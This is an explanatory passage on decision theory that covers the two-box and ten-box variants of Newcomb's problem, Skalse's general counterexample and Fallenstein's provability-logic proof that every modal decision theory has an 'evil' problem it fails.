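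One of Schwarz's examples has much the same structure as the two-box problem. Someone who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, knowing that having them would make their life miserable. Their father probably faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT follower with the same father is just as likely to exist, but can stay childless and happy. The father corresponds to the simulated agent, existence to the million in box B, and a happy life to the extra money in box A.

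Schwarz's argument doesn't favor CDT, though, because if a million dollars can't show that one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem, an extra $1,000 can't show that CDT is the better theory here. The two-box problem is more troublesome for people who do judge theories by winnings, as Yudkowsky urged CDT's defenders to do. In reply to a comment in 2019, Schwarz suggested testing instead which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He thought CDT would usually pass this test, but admitted that he couldn't prove it was the right one.

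### Which problems will agents meet?

Another commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought drnickbone's last question, about which problems agents are likely to face, was more important than the one about fairness. Since nobody knows the answer yet, the commenter argued against committing people or machines to a fixed formal theory, and preferred to make sure they can keep reasoning about decision theory as philosophers do now.

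Yudkowsky defended the fairness of Newcomb's problem by comparing it to real life. He borrowed a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. The rescue would cost the driver $20, and the hitchhiker promises to pay $100 on reaching home. The driver is selfish and good at reading faces, and will rescue only people who will pay. A CDT agent would have no reason to pay once it was home, so the driver leaves it behind. Yudkowsky saw little point in complaining that such a situation is unfair, because people do try to predict one another.

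A small change to the story gives the CDT agent the advantage. Suppose the driver can't read faces but knows roughly what fraction of hitchhikers follow TDT. If more than a fifth do, and they all pay, the driver gets back more than the $20 on average and so stops for everyone. TDT hitchhikers pay because drivers would stop for nobody if they didn't. CDT hitchhikers get home without paying and are $100 better off than TDT hitchhikers. But if CDT hitchhikers became so common that fewer than a fifth of all hitchhikers paid, the driver would stop picking anyone up.

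## Does every decision theory face a problem like this?

The two-box problem works only against theories whose followers one-box, since box B is otherwise empty for everyone. But *Problematic Problems for TDT* also contains a problem with ten boxes, and readers soon noticed that Omega could aim it at other theories too. This weakens the case a defender of CDT might make that TDT has a fault other theories lack.

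### The ten-box problem

Omega presents ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10. One contains $1 million and the rest are empty. The agent must take exactly one box, and it forfeits any winnings if it tries to take more. Before the agent came in, Omega repeatedly simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and put the million in the box that agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied for least likely, Omega chose the lowest-numbered one.

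A TDT agent treats the simulated agent as having the same probability of taking each box as it does. Omega puts the million in the box the simulated agent is least likely to take, so the TDT agent's chance of winning is its probability of taking that box. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 10%, so this chance is at most 10%, which the agent reaches only by choosing every box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, and Omega puts the million in box 1. The TDT agent wins $100,000 on average, while a CDT or EDT agent can follow the same reasoning, take box 1 and win the million every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 0.1%, while a CDT or EDT agent would still be certain to win.

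Choosing at random is usually a good defense against a predictor. A commenter described a game in which Omega simulates the agent who is playing and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent didn't take. Another commenter replied that the agent should toss a coin, and that people play such games all the time, for instance when choosing the combination for a safe or an escape route that guards might block.

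In the ten-box problem, Omega's choice is predictable even though the TDT agent's isn't. If Omega broke ties at random, every agent would win 10% of the time. But Omega always breaks ties by choosing the box with the smallest number, so anyone who knows that all ten boxes are tied knows that the million is in box 1. A TDT agent knows this too, but if it chose box 1 for that reason, the simulated agent would have done the same, and Omega would have put the million in box 2.

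This requires Omega to recognize an exact tie. One commenter objected that if Omega could only run simulations and count the results, it would see small random differences between the boxes, so nobody could predict which one it would fill. drnickbone replied that Omega could inspect the simulated program to see where it uses random numbers. Failing that, Omega could treat the boxes as tied if it found no statistically significant difference after a billion runs, though this might give the TDT agent slightly more than a 10% chance.

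### Favorite numbers

A TDT agent can do better if Omega doesn't reveal which TDT program it simulated. In the follow-up post, drnickbone gave every program a favorite number, 1 or 2, computed by scrambling its source code so that half of all programs get each number. A TDT agent always takes the box with its favorite number. If the simulated program's favorite is 1, it never takes boxes 2 to 10, so those nine tie and the million goes in box 2. If its favorite is 2, the million goes in box 1. The agent in the room wins if its favorite differs from the simulated program's, so it has a 50% chance. A CDT agent doesn't know which program Omega simulated either, so it can't do any better.

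Omega can prevent this by publishing the simulated program and showing it to the simulated agent as well. An agent whose own program is an exact match has to choose at random again, and everyone else takes box 1. Alternatively, Omega can keep the programs secret but measure how often a large random sample of TDT agents takes each box. If half of them take box 1 and half take box 2, the million goes in box 3 and they all lose. They do better by choosing at random, which puts the million back in box 1 for other kinds of agents to collect. Omega could also avoid mentioning TDT and sample the agents it expects to exist in the future. The result would be much the same if nearly all of them followed TDT.

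Other changes to the rules help TDT agents greatly. Suppose that Omega shows the simulated agent a different, randomly chosen program on each run. drnickbone gives every program an unlucky number from 1 to 10. An agent takes the box with the unlucky number of the program it is shown. If that is also its own unlucky number, it takes some other box 1% of the time. Over many runs, the simulated agent takes its own unlucky box 9.9% of the time and each of the others slightly more than 10% of the time, so the million goes in the simulated program's unlucky box. The agent in the room can see which program was simulated, so it wins 99.9% of the time.

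### Aiming the problem at any theory

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* replaced TDT in the ten-box problem with an arbitrary theory, XDT. An agent following XDT has at most a 10% chance of winning, while an agent following some other theory can simulate an XDT agent, work out which box Omega chose, and take it. The commenter suggested that there might be no best decision theory, a result closely analogous to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a new set with its own unproved statement. Another commenter said that someone could likewise add an exception to TDT for the problem that defeats it, but the amended theory would have its own problem, and no computable theory could include all the exceptions. The same commenter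 doubted that a better definition of fairness would help, comparing this to trying to prove arithmetic complete except for statements like Gödel's.

The argument assumes that XDT gives a definite answer. It isn't clear that CDT does when Omega simulates a CDT agent in the ten-box problem. drnickbone wondered whether the simulated agent would get stuck trying to simulate itself. If it did, it would take each box with probability zero, the boxes would tie, and the million would go in box 1. But a real CDT agent might work this out and take box 1. The simulated agent should then have taken box 1 too.

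*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) gives a simpler version. An agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if a decision theory, XDT, permits taking it, and contains $2,000 otherwise. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT permits either box, or recommends tossing a coin, the opaque box is again empty, so an agent that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT and better than those who take the opaque box.

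Skalse thinks this problem is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what XDT permits, which must be possible if anyone can follow it, and doesn't have to predict what the agent in the room will do. The boxes also contain the same sums for everyone, so a follower of XDT can't complain, as Joyce's Rachel did, that other people had better options.

A defender of XDT could still say that agents following different theories face different problems, even in identical surroundings. An agent that knows it follows XDT will believe that the opaque box will be empty if it takes it. An agent following another theory has no reason to believe this. Skalse finds the reply plausible but notes that it also applies to Newcomb's problem. CDT and EDT agents who know their own theories can predict what they will do and infer what is in box B, so they too would face different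 problems.

The defender might instead say that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But then an agent following another theory is surely also right to take the opaque box and collect $2,000. What is rational would depend on which theory an agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

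### Fallenstein's proof

In November 2014, Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about a precisely defined class of decision theories. The definitions use provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about what can be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. *A primer on provability logic* explains that this language adds one symbol, meaning "it is provable that", to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not".

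In this setting, a decision problem is a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst, with a statement of when the agent gets each one. These statements have blanks for the agent's actions. A decision theory is a list of actions, with a statement of when the agent takes each one. These statements have blanks for the outcomes, but an outcome may appear only after "it is provable that". An agent can therefore take an action because it provably leads to the best outcome, but it can't run the problem, which may itself run the agent.

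Combining a theory with a problem makes their definitions circular, since the action depends on the outcome and the outcome on the action. A theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution whenever the circle passes through "it is provable that". For example, a statement equivalent to "this statement is not provable" is also equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is consistent". All solutions are provably equivalent, so every theory in the class gives exactly one answer to every problem, and the difficulty about CDT in the ten-box problem can't arise here.

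Fallenstein also makes fairness precise. A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. With *a* and *b* for two agents' actions, and *P* for the outcomes they lead to, this means

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*)).

The problem is provably extensional if this formula is provable. The formula is always provable when the statements about outcomes refer to what the agent does but not to what is provable about it. Newcomb's problem is therefore provably extensional if Omega predicts by running the agent's program.

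According to the theorem, every theory *T* in the class does worse than some simple rival on a provably extensional problem, which Fallenstein calls *T*'s "evil" problem. This problem first computes what *T* recommends for the problem itself, then gives the second-best outcome to an agent that follows the recommendation and the best outcome to an agent that does anything else. With two actions, the outcomes are as follows.

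| What the agent does | If *T* recommends action 1 | If *T* recommends action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes action 1 | second-best outcome | best outcome |
| Takes action 2 | best outcome | second-best outcome |

*T*'s recommendation is a mathematical fact, so only one of the two columns is ever relevant, and within that column the outcome depends only on the agent's action. In the formal version, the statement for the best outcome is that the agent's action differs from *T*'s, and the statement for the second-best is that the actions match. Neither statement refers to what is provable about the agent, so the problem is provably extensional. An agent that follows *T* always matches it and therefore gets the second-best outcome.

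The rival can be a very simple rule, since either "always take action 1" or "always take action 2" gets the best outcome. Such a rule would be useless in most other problems, and it has an evil problem of its own, but it is enough to show that *T* isn't the best theory for every fair problem.

### How stronger axioms help

The theorem applies to modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory that Vladimir Slepnev formulated in provability logic. A modal UDT agent starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that one of its actions would lead to it. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it never finds a proof for any outcome, it takes action 1.

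On its own evil problem, a modal UDT agent gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. It could prove that an action leads to the best outcome only by proving that it won't take that action. But finding such a proof would make it take the action, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. The agent therefore finds no such proof and moves on to the second-best outcome, proves that action 1 leads to it, and takes action 1. A different agent that took action 2 would get the best outcome.

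Fallenstein showed that this can be repaired for any one provably extensional problem. Each action in such a problem leads to a single outcome for everyone, so someone could add true axioms to Peano arithmetic that say which action leads to which outcome. A modal UDT agent that searches for proofs from the enlarged set of axioms will choose the best action. In the example, it would learn that action 2 leads to the best outcome and take it. It can do this because the problem refers to the version without the extra axioms, just as Bob could two-box because Omega had simulated Alice. The new version has its own evil problem, of course, and would need still more axioms to solve it. (Kenny Easwaran, Nate Soares and Fallenstein had already proved a similar result for UDT agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.)

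*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem, suggested by a commenter named Paul. It addresses the concern that adding axioms about the outcomes seems to give the agent the answers. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival in the class if modal UDT's axioms prove what the rival does and which outcome the rival gets. Suppose the axioms prove that the rival takes action 2 and gets the third-best outcome. Since the problem is provably extensional, they also prove that a modal UDT agent would get the third-best outcome by taking action 2. The agent searches from the best outcome down, so it will either take action 2 or have already found a way to get an outcome at least as good.

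According to a comment on the post, the extra axioms don't have to mention the problem or the rival. The agent can use a single statement from a series that begins with "Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction" and continues with "Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that it proves a contradiction". For any problem and rival in this setting, some statement in the series is strong enough. In the two-action example, the second statement lets an agent prove that the original version takes action 1, and so take action 2 itself.

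### Does the winner only think for longer?

A commenter replied to Fallenstein that a CDT agent that beats a UDT agent in this way has to think for longer, because it must work out what the UDT agent will do before making its own choice. On this view, the problem is just a calculation slightly too hard for the UDT agent, so it is unsurprising that an agent with more time does better. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what the CDT agent had decided, which suggests that the CDT agent has more information but isn't wiser.

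A rival that always takes action 2 doesn't think, so the point about thinking time doesn't apply to it. The point about information still does, because a UDT agent that learned the rival's action and outcome could copy it. This is essentially the stronger theorem.

But the commenter soon noticed a variation on Newcomb's problem that poses a problem for this reply. In this variation, the probability that box B is full equals the probability that a UDT agent would one-box after hearing that the CDT agent two-boxes. Telling the real UDT agent about the CDT agent's choice doesn't help it, because the simulated agent has heard the same thing. If the real agent copies the CDT agent, so does the simulated one, and box B is empty. So the UDT agent one-boxes, and the CDT agent still gets $1,000 more.

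Fallenstein pointed out that there are two ways to ask whether an agent could have done better. One is to replace it with a different agent, as the theorems above do. On *T*'s evil problem, some replacement gets the best outcome. The other is to ask what would have happened if the same agent had acted differently. If *T* had recommended the other action, an agent following *T* would still have matched that recommendation and got the second-best outcome, so in this sense the agent loses nothing by following *T*.

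### When the outcome depends on what is provable

The positive results don't extend to problems in which the outcome depends on what is provable about the agent. Suppose action 2 always leads to the second-best outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless it is provable that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But a modal UDT agent using Peano arithmetic can prove that if it takes action 1, then it is provable that it doesn't. It concludes that action 1 leads to the worst outcome and takes action 2. Fallenstein's proof doesn't cover versions with stronger axioms, but one can build a similar problem for each of them.

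No theory in Fallenstein's class succeeds in both of the following problems, in which an agent chooses between actions *a* and *b*. In the first, the agent gets a good outcome only if it is provable that it takes *a*, and in the second, only if it is provable that it takes *b*. "Always take *a*" succeeds in the first problem, and "always take *b*" succeeds in the second.

To succeed in both, a theory would have to provably recommend *a* in one problem and *b* in the other. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so every statement beginning "it is provable that" would be true. Since the theory's recommendations depend only on such statements, it would recommend the same action in both problems. A proof that it recommends different actions would therefore prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that Peano arithmetic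 can't prove this unless it is inconsistent, so the theory must fail in at least one of the two problems.
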